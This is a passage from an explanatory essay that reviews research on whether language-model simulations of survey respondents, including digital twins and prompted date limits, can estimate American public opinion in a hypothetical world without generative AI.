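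The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions has at least two likely causes. A model's training text includes thousands of reports of the president's approval rating, so the model may partly be recalling the result. Opinions of Trump also follow party lines so closely that a persona's party nearly determines the answer. Neither factor helps the model with a question about a new proposal, or one on which opinion doesn't follow party lines.

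Elections allow a cleaner test because the votes are eventually counted. Recht points out that this count is much more real than the share of voters who would choose a candidate today. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated surveys and polling averages from the same day with the results of 14 races. The error in the margin between the two main candidates was 8.3 points for the simulations and 6.4 for the polling averages, calculated as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses.

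An error in a candidate's share produces an error twice as large in the margin, because a point wrongly given to one candidate is taken from the other. The typical error in a candidate's share was therefore about 4 points for the simulations and 3 for the polls. The simulations did worse but were not hopeless, and with only 14 races, a few unusual results could account for much of the difference. Senate elections are also among the most polled and most partisan subjects in American life, so the test is weak evidence of how a simulator would do on a subject that nobody has surveyed.

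Polls of opinion in a present-day world without AI cannot exist. Pollsters have asked about gun laws for decades, but never in a 2026 without chatbots. Memorised polls from the real world can even distort the estimate. Suppose 58 per cent of adults want stricter gun laws today and 54 per cent would in the no-AI world. A model that has memorised recent polls may answer 58 for both worlds, which would make the estimated effect of AI zero instead of four points. The same memorisation would help the model score very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

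The party differences in the model's training data should carry over better, because Republicans and Democrats would still disagree about guns in a world without chatbots. For a long-standing partisan question, the error may therefore fall between the 2 points THESEUS had on familiar questions and the 12.8 points it had on others. Even a 2-point error is half the size of a 4-point AI effect. A paired estimate might not cancel the error, because the model's training data includes polls from only one of the two worlds.

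### Groups and spread

In September 2026, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center tested silicon samples by comparing high-quality polls with surveys of *digital twins*, personas each built from one real person's interview or earlier survey answers. The twin surveys estimated the public mood poorly, above all among Republicans and Black adults, and their results changed with the AI model that generated them. Pew is not neutral, since *How Pew Research Center is, and is not using AI* (Deane, 2026) says that only real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to model public opinion.

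The Pew chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both distortions could arise if the model gives every persona its most likely answer. Suppose each member of one group has a 60 per cent chance of saying yes, and each member of another has a 60 per cent chance of saying no. The model would have everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. This explanation is plausible because Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions.

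Verasight's tests point to a similar loss of variety. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, tried questions on both political and non-political subjects and found that simulations failed on both kinds. On questions that allowed several answers, the language model systematically ignored some of the options that people selected, according to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*

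The firm's better averages also masked errors for particular groups. According to figures quoted by FlowingData, the average error for the main demographic groups in the first test was about 8 points, and the error in Black respondents' disapproval of Trump was as large as 15. Some of these errors must have cancelled out in the national totals, where the best model was off by only about 4 points.

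The strongest evidence against simulated subgroup estimates comes from *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026). It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology and values. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Overall, their answers were less accurate than giving every group the average answer of the whole survey. If 60 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men support a policy, for example, that method assigns 54 per cent to both and is wrong by 6 points each time.

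Ratto also complicates Pew's finding of exaggeration, because the models magnified group differences on some topics and shrank them on others. Their answers rarely showed correctly which groups differed most. On some questions, the models erased real differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, while sharpening differences by education, sex and race. A single correction factor would therefore not work for all questions, because some gaps need to be reduced and others widened.

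Exaggerated gaps between groups can distort even a national percentage. A researcher might adjust the personas because they think that, without AI, the share of Democrats would be 3 points higher and the share of Republicans 3 points lower. If support for a gun law is really 40 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, this adjustment should raise national support by 1.2 points. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, post-trained models roughly doubled group differences. With a simulated gap of 80 points, the same adjustment raises support by 2.4 points. A paired estimate does not remove this error, because the adjustment applies to only one of the two worlds.

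Ratto found that the models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. If AI has affected these groups differently from everyone else, for instance because they use chatbots less or have lost more jobs to them, a simulation will be least accurate for the people on whom AI's effect has been most distinctive.

### Digital twins

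Most of these failures involve personas that describe types of people. A digital twin contains far more information about one person, so it should do better. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from interview transcripts and tested how well each twin predicted its person's answers to the General Social Survey. Because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice, the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. The twins scored 85 per cent on this measure. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers, a twin with that score predicts 68 per cent of that person's answers correctly.

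That very promising figure for digital twins is hard to interpret without knowing how well a cruder method would do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. The project, led by Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School, used a panel of Americans who had each answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 and asked it to respond as that person. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, covering subjects such as politics, privacy, news and jobs. They registered the plans and all 164 outcomes in advance so that they could not select favorable outcomes afterwards.

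The studies scored accuracy by how far the simulated twin's answer was from the person's. If a person answers 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the twin answers 5, the twin is off by a fifth of the scale and scores 0.8. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers would have scored 0.629, and people's own consistency on a different set of tasks was 0.817. Personas with only 14 demographic facts did almost as well as the full twins, and the small difference could easily have been chance.

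On average, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.197. The twins' answers can therefore account for about 4 per cent (the square of the correlation) of the differences between people. Accuracy can still be 75 per cent because it measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's, whereas correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. If nearly everyone rates a product 6 or 7, twins that always answer 6.5 are very accurate but show none of those differences. In one study of people's sense of lacking control, the full personas raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

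Peng and colleagues also caution against comparing their correlation with the higher one that Park and colleagues reported. Park's team calculated it across one person's answers to many questions, so a twin can score well by giving generally popular answers, even without any information about the person. Peng's team calculated it across people for one outcome, so a twin has to predict which people will give higher answers than others. Peng's team adds that Park's test used an established survey, whose results could have been in the model's training data.

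For estimating no-AI opinion, population averages matter more than individual answers, and the added detail did not improve the averages at all. The twins' average answer differed from the real average by 0.352 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how far answers vary around their average). On a yes-or-no question with an evenly split public, an error of that size would be almost 18 percentage points. Peng's team calculate that a survey of about ten randomly chosen people would estimate the average equally well. The detail made the twins' answers more varied, but they were still less varied than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

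The twins in the study did distinguish between people better than a conventional machine-learning program, which would have needed about 180 participants' answers to each new question to reach the same correlation. They did comparatively well on social questions and personality measures, but political questions were among their weaknesses. Twins of people with moderate political views were more accurate than twins of people further from the centre. Twins were also more accurate for people with higher education and income, which agrees with Ratto's findings.

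### Typical answers in place of individual ones

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer an explanation of why simulations sometimes get averages right while revealing little about individuals. Their study covered 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each participant's attributes, including personal values, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own.

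Suppose a survey asked every 55-year-old Portuguese teacher who cares strongly about tradition how much they trust the police, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers would vary, averaging perhaps 6. A real teacher might say 3 because of a bad experience. A model given only this profile tends to produce its estimate of the typical answer, such as 6.

The correlations fit this account. The models' answers matched the estimated average for people of the same profile more closely (correlations of 0.59 and 0.55) than the real participants' answers did (0.44). They correlated only weakly, at 0.28 and 0.26, with the answers of the actual person behind the profile.

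Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*, meaning that the persona fixes the simulated answer much more firmly than the same facts fix a real person's answer. The attributes explained 19 per cent of the variation in human answers. Measured on the same human scale, they produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Asking a model again with the same persona restored little of the missing individuality, because the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the human variation that the attributes left unexplained.

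The models also relied on a few attributes at a time, usually those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. This suggests a risk for prompts that describe a world without AI. Such a prompt adds an attribute to the persona, and the model may give it far more weight than a real person would on any question close to technology.

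Simulating only typical answers can still give an accurate average, since a population's average is the average of its groups' typical answers. But the models' typical answers were inaccurate. Suchecki and Florès found that each model shifted all answers by the same amount, which differed between models. Such a shift could cancel out in a paired estimate but would remain in a gap estimate.

### Matching the answers but not the respondents

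A simulation could pass every test so far even if its respondents combined answers in ways that no real person does. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compared whole respondents, treating each as a list of answers to 100 questions. They measured the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers.

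For every real person, the researchers found the most similar simulated person and recorded the distance between them. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only the worst-matched 5 per cent exceed, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real people:

$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d_{95}(\text{real person to nearest simulated person})}{d_{95}(\text{real person to nearest other real person})}.$$

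A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as a second sample of real people would. Higher values mean some kinds of people have no close counterpart in the simulated sample.

The researchers tested six models, two small commercial ones and four with downloadable weights, on American data from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each persona had up to eight demographic or political attributes, and each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers so that later answers could build on them. For comparison, they also generated respondents with two simple statistical methods. One drew each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring any connection between questions. The other, called a Gaussian copula, also reproduced how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related.

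| How the respondents were generated | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Separate draws from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Drawing each answer separately produces incoherent people, who may be devout on one question and atheist on the next. Even so, these draws covered the real public better than any of the language models did in the main test. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the answers of the same people used to test them, while the language models were given only the attributes. But the language models got part of the same advantage when their percentages were corrected with the real ones, and none performed nearly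 as well as the copula.

Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people who closely resembled some real respondents but clustered around common types. On the election survey, Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-5.4 nano also produced people unlike anyone in the real sample. Ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal either fault. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their interview-based twins, too, could predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together across the sample.

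A poor match between simulated and real respondents does little harm for a single question about gun laws. It matters more if the simulated people talk to one another. Someone who agrees with Republicans on guns and Democrats on wages can carry arguments between the two parties, and a simulated population without such people might split in ways the real one would not.

### What richer personas and fine-tuning add

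Defenders of silicon samples reply that human surveys are imperfect too. CMOtech UK reported a comparison of several online human panels with a synthetic audience sold by the company Electric Twin. Voting intention differed by up to 20 points between the human panels, although all of them used the same quotas and weighting. On most questions, the synthetic results fell within the human range. The disagreement between panels is a good reason not to treat any one poll as the truth, and it means that some of the apparent errors in other tests come from the polls. But a wider range is easier to fall within, and a method only as good as the worst human panel could not detect a shift of a few points caused by AI.

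The technique is also better at producing rankings than percentages. PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive asked models for free-text reactions to personal-care products, then converted the reactions to ratings by comparing them with reference statements. According to Suchecki and Florès, the method ranked the products by purchase intent about 90 per cent as reliably as repeated human surveys, across 57 surveys with 9,300 responses. A similar ranking could help identify the questions on which AI has changed opinion most, though it would not measure the size of the change.

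A more ambitious reply is that the personas in most tests have too little detail and the models are too general. Some evidence supports this. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used models to predict people's incomes and how much they would want to be paid to give up various goods. Adding information beyond demographics made the predictions significantly more accurate. Letting the model look up relevant records improved them further, as did *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case human survey data. The gains varied between goods and between demographic groups.

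Richer personas have had less success with the averages that a no-AI estimate needs. Peng's team gave their twins answers to 500 questions, which improved the ranking of individuals but not the averages. Kumagae and Kaneko tried including a simulated person's full history of answers, allowing the models more reasoning and using the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With some of these changes, a model did as well as the separate draws or slightly better, but none matched the copula. Rich personas also pose a problem specific to no-AI estimates, because a twin built from a 2026 interview already reflects any effect AI has had on that person's views. An interview from 2021 avoids this but leaves out five years of the person's life.

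Fine-tuning addresses the problem more directly. A developer shows the model many combinations of persona, question and real answer, and adjusts it until the probabilities it assigns to the answers resemble the real frequencies. This could undo some of the narrowing that post-training causes, but it may not work on new material. Peng and colleagues built versions of their twins on Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on human choices from a large collection of psychology experiments, and found its performance unsatisfactory overall. They suggest that the cause may have been the older Llama model underneath, or differences between Centaur's training examples and their studies.

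Kim and Lee's system was far more accurate when its fine-tuning data included answers to the same question from other years. For a long-running question about gun laws, a researcher could fine-tune a model on answers from before late 2022, which AI had hardly affected. The model would then be extending a trend, with the weaknesses of any four-year forecast. This wouldn't work for a question first asked in 2024, because every available answer was given after AI had spread and would teach the model the opinions it is supposed to exclude.

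*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that correct a simulation with a small human sample. The same obstacle limits these methods, because researchers cannot survey even a few people from a world without AI. A simulator that misjudges the level of opinion might still predict how opinion changes, though. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in which GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 real experiments.

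## Can simulations predict how opinion changes?

The AI effect is the difference between two percentages, one for the world with AI and one for the world without it. A simulator can estimate this difference well even if it gets both percentages wrong, because errors that are the same in both worlds cancel. The paired estimate relies on this. However, a simulator that matches today's polls exactly may still predict incorrectly how opinion would change.

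To estimate AI's effect on opinion, a simulator must respond correctly to an *intervention*, a change to one thing with everything else left free to respond. Removing generative AI from the years since 2022 would be an enormous intervention. Researchers have tested simulators on much smaller ones, comparing their predictions with the results of experiments on real people.

### Seventy survey experiments

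The study that Bickley describes, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with a total of 119,330 participants. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show one group a short text and another a different text or none, and ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the *treatment effect*. The 70 experiments include 469 of these effects. The researchers who ran the experiments had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

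Ashokkumar and colleagues then used GPT-4 to simulate the participants. Each prompt described a hypothetical American and included the experimental message and the survey questions, and the model estimated how that person would respond. They repeated this for each condition of an experiment and compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict the effect. A paired estimate of the AI effect works the same way.

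The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, and Bickley notes that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

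GPT-4 could have done well by reproducing published results from its training data. To check this, the researchers separately analyzed experiments that were unpublished and not posted online by the model's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high. This matters for estimating opinion in a world without AI, because there are no results from that world to reproduce.

The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. According to Bickley, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones. A correlation can't reveal this kind of error. If three messages really raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still 1.

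Halving every prediction would not reliably fix that, because simulations can also understate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used a large archive of experiments in which readers saw different headlines for news stories, and asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, how often a typical user would click on each headline. The predicted effect was only 39 per cent of the real one. The two studies used different models and outcomes, so they don't contradict each other, but they give researchers no general correction. A simulated AI effect of 8 points could mean a real one of 4 if the simulator exaggerates as GPT-4 did, or more than 20 if it understates effects as GPT-4o mini did with headlines.

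Simulators have also done worse outside the main archive. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 measured effects, though their accuracy was still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else. For example, a message might persuade Democrats but not Republicans. AI's influence on opinion probably includes many interactions, because people ask chatbots different things and trust them to different degrees.

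Levels of opinion and differences in opinion also need separate tests because a simulation's accuracy for a group can vary between the two. Pew's researchers found especially large errors in the simulated opinions of Republicans. In the 70 experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects were broadly accurate across demographic groups, and where accuracy differed, it was sometimes higher for Republicans.

Fine-tuning may help more here than it does with polls. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. On studies not in the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36 per cent more closely. A model fine-tuned on recent polls would learn the opinions of a world with AI, but it can learn how people react to an argument from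 an experiment run in 2015, and those reactions may have changed much less.

### Forecasting trials without simulating people

A model can also predict an effect without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials.

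Newer models are harder to test fairly because their training text includes more of the published studies and some can search the web, as Hewitt explains in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025). To address this, Vivalt used only papers whose results came out after each model's training cutoff, excluded those with earlier public disclosures, and gave the models no web access.

The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. The mean error was larger, at 0.098 standard deviations or 4.9 points, because some forecasts were far off. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the real results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so Astra came nowhere near doubling the size of effects as GPT-4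 did.

The results are impressive, but the errors are small partly because most of the effects are small. Always predicting the average effect of the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 standard deviations, or 4.1 points. Astra did clearly better, but a typical error of 2.7 points would still leave the size of a 4-point AI effect very uncertain.

Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the real result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, including Astra, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. An estimate of no-AI opinion badly needs a range like this. But we know that these ranges are about the right width only from comparing them with real results that arrived afterwards.

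Even Recht, who is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples, calls language models excellent at prediction and cites Vivalt's work. That work supports asking a model to estimate an effect directly rather than adding up the answers of simulated people. Vivalt's models had a detailed plan that specified who would receive what and when, and longer plans tended to go with better forecasts. A researcher could ask Astra how much generative AI has changed support for stricter gun laws, but would struggle to describe the treatment, because nobody has written a comparable plan for removing AI from American life.

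### Filling in missing years

Old surveys also record how opinion changed outside experiments. Kim and Lee tested whether their system could estimate answers for years in which the General Social Survey did not ask a question, a task they call *retrodiction*. A language model turns the question's wording into a list of numbers. The system learns two more lists from the survey's answers, one for the respondent and one for the year. It then combines all three to predict whether that person would agree.

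Kim and Lee tested their system by removing every answer to a question in a given year and having it predict the percentage who agreed. The average error was 3.4 percentage points when the missing year fell between years with answers, 4.6 when it came before all of them, and 4.9 when it came after. Predictions for years eight or more away from the nearest answers were only slightly worse than those for closer years.

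The correlation between predicted and real percentages was above 0.98 for missing years. It was 0.68 for questions the system had never seen in any year, and only about a third of those predictions came within 10 points. Neither correlation is strong evidence that the system can predict change, because each covers many different questions. If support stays near 90 per cent for one policy and near 10 per cent for another, a system that predicts those levels will score very well even if it misses a 3-point shift in either.

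Following a single question over time is a better test of change. The survey began asking in 2006 whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, so Kim and Lee compared the system's estimates for earlier years with polls by other organisations. The estimates followed the gradual rise in support that those polls recorded from 1992. The system can also estimate opinion for years after a question was dropped. The survey stopped asking in 1996 about busing Black and white children to integrate schools. When Gallup asked a similar question in 2019, the result was close to the system's prediction.

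Across all the years that the survey had missed, the predictions differed from other organisations' polls by 12.0 points on average. The survey's own results differed from those polls by 11.2 points on the same questions in the same years, because of differences in sampling and design. The predictions were therefore nearly as close to the outside polls as a real survey was. However, these differences are far too large for the comparison to confirm an AI effect of a few points.

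This success depends on having other survey answers from the same year. When Kim and Lee hid the answers to one question in 2010, the system still learned about the respondents and the year from their answers to many other questions. A no-AI 2026 has no respondents, so there are no answers to learn from. The system also learns how opinion differs between years, but those differences reflect everything that changed, and it cannot separate the effect of one cause from the rest.

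### One change in the prompt brings others with it

Gui and Toubia (2023) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing one fact in a prompt and leaving every other word the same does not always solve that problem, because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy one of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. They gave about 1,000 Americans the same choices. As the price rose, fewer real people bought the product, but purchases by the simulated shoppers rose at first and then fell.

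To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in other details of the scene. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products, and a later expiry date. These things do go together in real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the price. Real participants don't have this problem, because a price on a screen can't change what they paid last month. The model has to make up a simulated shopper's past purchases, so the price in the scenario can affect them.

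The prompt could mean two different things. It could ask what people do when someone *sets* the price at 5 dollars, or what they do when the price *happens to be* 5 dollars. Statisticians write the difference as

$$P(Y \mid do(D)) \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y \mid D),$$

where $Y$ is the purchase, $D$ is the price and *do* marks a deliberate change. Most of a model's training text describes things that happened to be so, and the model is likely to answer accordingly. Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not solve this. If two questions have different correct answers but the researcher uses the same prompt for both, any model must get at least one of them wrong.

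The phrase "nobody uses chatbots" is especially risky for this reason. In real text, a place where nobody uses chatbots is usually in the past. Suppose a researcher asks the model to answer as a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio who knows nobody who has ever used an AI chatbot, and the question is whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry. The researcher means Ohio in 2026 without chatbots, but the model may answer as if the teacher lived in Ohio in 2012.

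To see what this would do to the estimate, suppose 70 per cent of adults would say yes in 2026 with or without AI, and 50 per cent would have said yes in 2012. The true AI effect is zero. If half the simulated people in the no-AI condition answer as if it were 2012, the simulated figure is

$$0.5 \times 70 + 0.5 \times 50 = 60 \text{ per cent}.$$

The simulation of the actual world gives 70, so the paired estimate wrongly attributes a 10-point rise in support for same-sex marriage to AI. Even if only one simulated person in ten answers as if it were 2012, the false effect is 2 points. The error changes direction on questions where opinion has moved the other way. Americans' confidence in Congress has fallen since the 1990s, so the same error would make AI look responsible for a decline in trust.

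A researcher could not detect this problem from the simulated opinions alone, because a yes from a persona answering as if it were 2012 looks the same as a yes from one answering as if it were 2026. Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank method could help. The researcher could ask the same personas what year it is, who is president and what their rent costs, and check whether the answers change when the scenario has no chatbots.

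Stating the year in the prompt should remove the crudest version of the mistake. But the model might still simulate a world where the government has banned AI, or a teacher who lives somewhere remote, and ruling out each possibility takes another sentence. Gui and Toubia found that extra details can do harm. When they fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise, as though only relative price mattered. In another test, they gradually expanded the personas from 14 characteristics to 30, and the errors shrank at first and then grew. A long paragraph on the absence of AI could likewise make simulated people give that absence far too much weight.

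Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they tell the model that it is an expert predicting customers' behaviour, that the price is random, and what the price range is. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent. After fine-tuning on real purchase decisions, the average error in the share of people buying was 11.3 points with the revised prompt, compared with 13.4 with the best ordinary prompt.

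For the no-AI estimate, the equivalent prompt would specify that the two worlds are identical until late 2022 and differ afterwards only in the wide use of generative AI and its consequences. That is much clearer than "nobody uses chatbots". But models' training data includes many experiments with random prices or messages, and none that removed AI from a country. The revised prompt also requires a forecast, so the answer would again depend on the model's assumptions about AI's influence.

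The same objection applies in principle to the 70 survey experiments, which Gui and Toubia list among the studies that kept simulated participants unaware of the design. GPT-4 still did well on them, probably because an argument for vaccination gives little information about the reader's decade, income or neighbourhood, so adding it changes little else about the simulated reader. A price gives more information about these things, and the absence of a technology that half the country uses gives much more.

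### From a short message to four years of AI

A participant in a survey experiment might read a few paragraphs about climate change and answer questions straight afterwards. A simulation can include the same paragraphs in the model's prompt, so the model and the participant respond to the same text. But nobody could write a prompt that describes everything AI has contributed to one person's life since 2022, let alone everyone's.

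An effect that a survey experiment measures within minutes may fade by the following week, or it may grow as the person hears the same argument again and repeats it to friends. A simulator that predicts immediate reactions perfectly could therefore still overestimate or underestimate the lasting effect. A survey experiment also leaves the rest of society unchanged, whereas removing AI would change what people hear from one another.

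Some tests come closer to ordinary life. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78 per cent accuracy, though complex social issues appear to be one of its limits. Vivalt's sample includes a study of school phone bans, which take a technology away from people who were used to it. But a ban covers only part of the day, and researchers can compare the school with others that still allow phones, whereas they have no United States without chatbots to compare with the real one.

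Dividing AI's influence into many small treatments and adding up the results would not solve this problem. If ten separate influences, such as chatbot answers, AI-written posts and news about job losses, each raised support for a policy by 0.4 points, the total would be 4 points. A simulator that doubles every effect, as GPT-4 did, would estimate 8, because errors in the same direction also add up. Adding the effects also assumes that none of them alters another, and GPT-4 did worst at predicting interactions.

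Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that there is still limited guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour. Hewitt's test, as Miller reports it, is whether the new use is close enough to uses that researchers have already validated. Removing AI from four years of social life fails that test by a wide margin, so a numerical estimate of AI's effect from a simulation deserves little trust. A simulator could reasonably predict whether gun owners would react differently to a chatbot's summary of a background-check bill than to a newspaper's, a narrower question that passes the test or nearly passes it. To turn that prediction into a national percentage, a researcher would also need to know how many people read such summaries, what they would have read instead and how long the effect lasted.

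## Can a model be told to ignore AI?

The easiest way to simulate the no-AI world is to tell a current model that generative AI never came into wide use, then ask it about gun laws. This instruction can change too much. For example, a model simulating a present-day teacher who knows nobody with a chatbot might answer as a teacher would have in 2012. The instruction can also change too little, because the model keeps what it learned from text written after AI had spread.

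No published study appears to have tested telling a model to ignore AI. The nearest evidence comes from *prompted date limits*, which tell a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. Researchers mostly want them for testing whether a model could have forecast events it has already read about. They are only a proxy for the no-AI case because they exclude everything after the date, while a no-AI prompt excludes only AI and its effects and keeps later events such as elections and shootings. The no-AI task is probably harder, because the model has to work out what AI changed.

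### Facts, word meanings and consequences

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested date limits in prompts on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, using three sets of questions. The first has 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second has 303 words with new meanings. For example, under a limit of 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third has 689 questions about the consequences of events after the limit.

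The researchers wrote two prompts. Both give the model a knowledge cutoff date and tell it to assume it never learned anything later. One also lets the model think step by step, but forbids it to reason from later events or trends.

The Tokyo Olympics show why it is difficult to make a model ignore an event's consequences. The organisers scheduled the Games for 2020, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021. A model told to use no information from after 2018 should answer 2020 when asked for the year of the Games. Even a model that refuses to discuss COVID-19 can still answer 2021, because the question doesn't mention the pandemic and the model has to identify that the later date depends on it.

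On average, the prompts succeeded on about 82.5 per cent of the facts and 70 per cent of the word meanings, but on only 19.2 per cent of the consequences. To succeed on facts and consequences, the model only had to switch from one of two answers to the other when prompted. Estimating a percentage is harder because there is no short list of answers to switch between.

Gao and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models did much better on consequences. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a range where the two prompts produced different rates.

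| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1–84.6 | 66.7 | 70.1–72.3 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 88.7–89.9 | 56.8–61.7 | 47.8–53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4–81.6 | 57.1–57.8 | 12.5–15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5–86.5 | 69.3–74.6 | 14.4–20.1 |

A reasoning model can presumably trace the date 2021 back to the pandemic and then remove the delay. This is encouraging, but it depends on the model knowing the link. One of the questions involving AI is how someone in 2021 would expect the share price of the chipmaker NVIDIA to change in 2023. The expected answer is gradual growth, because the generative AI boom that drove the price up had not yet begun. The financial press widely covered the effect of the boom on the price. Nobody has documented a similar connection between AI and support for stricter gun laws, so a reasoning model would have nothing to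 trace.

### Better instructions

The wording and position of the limit affect how well a model follows it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models used less later knowledge when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Putting the limit before the question also worked better than putting it afterwards. Since all these versions mean the same thing, the researchers conclude that models respond to surface wording and have no stable way of checking whether a fact is allowed.

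The instruction "Imagine that nobody uses chatbots" resembles the weaker wording. The stronger equivalent would be "Use only information that does not depend on AI", but nobody knows how to sort information about public opinion that way.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved compliance by having the model write one or two short sentences before answering. In *Self-Recall*, the model restates its date limit. In *Question-Recall*, it lists relevant facts from before the limit, with their years. For the Olympics, it might write that Tokyo won the right to host the 2020 Games in 2013. Using Self-Recall and then Question-Recall raised the share of correct answers about consequences from 39.0 to 58.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Asai's team kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a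 limit. This partly explains why the starting points are much higher than Gao's results, and it means the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

Telling GPT-4o to "think step by step" cut its score from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent. Asai and colleagues suspect open-ended reasoning brings up the later facts the model is supposed to ignore.

Recall would help less with estimating opinion in a world without AI. A researcher could have the model list what it knows about gun politics before late 2022, which might anchor its answer in that period. But the world without AI continues through 2025, and the model has no facts from 2023 onward that are free of AI's influence.

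### Knowledge that the model doesn't mention

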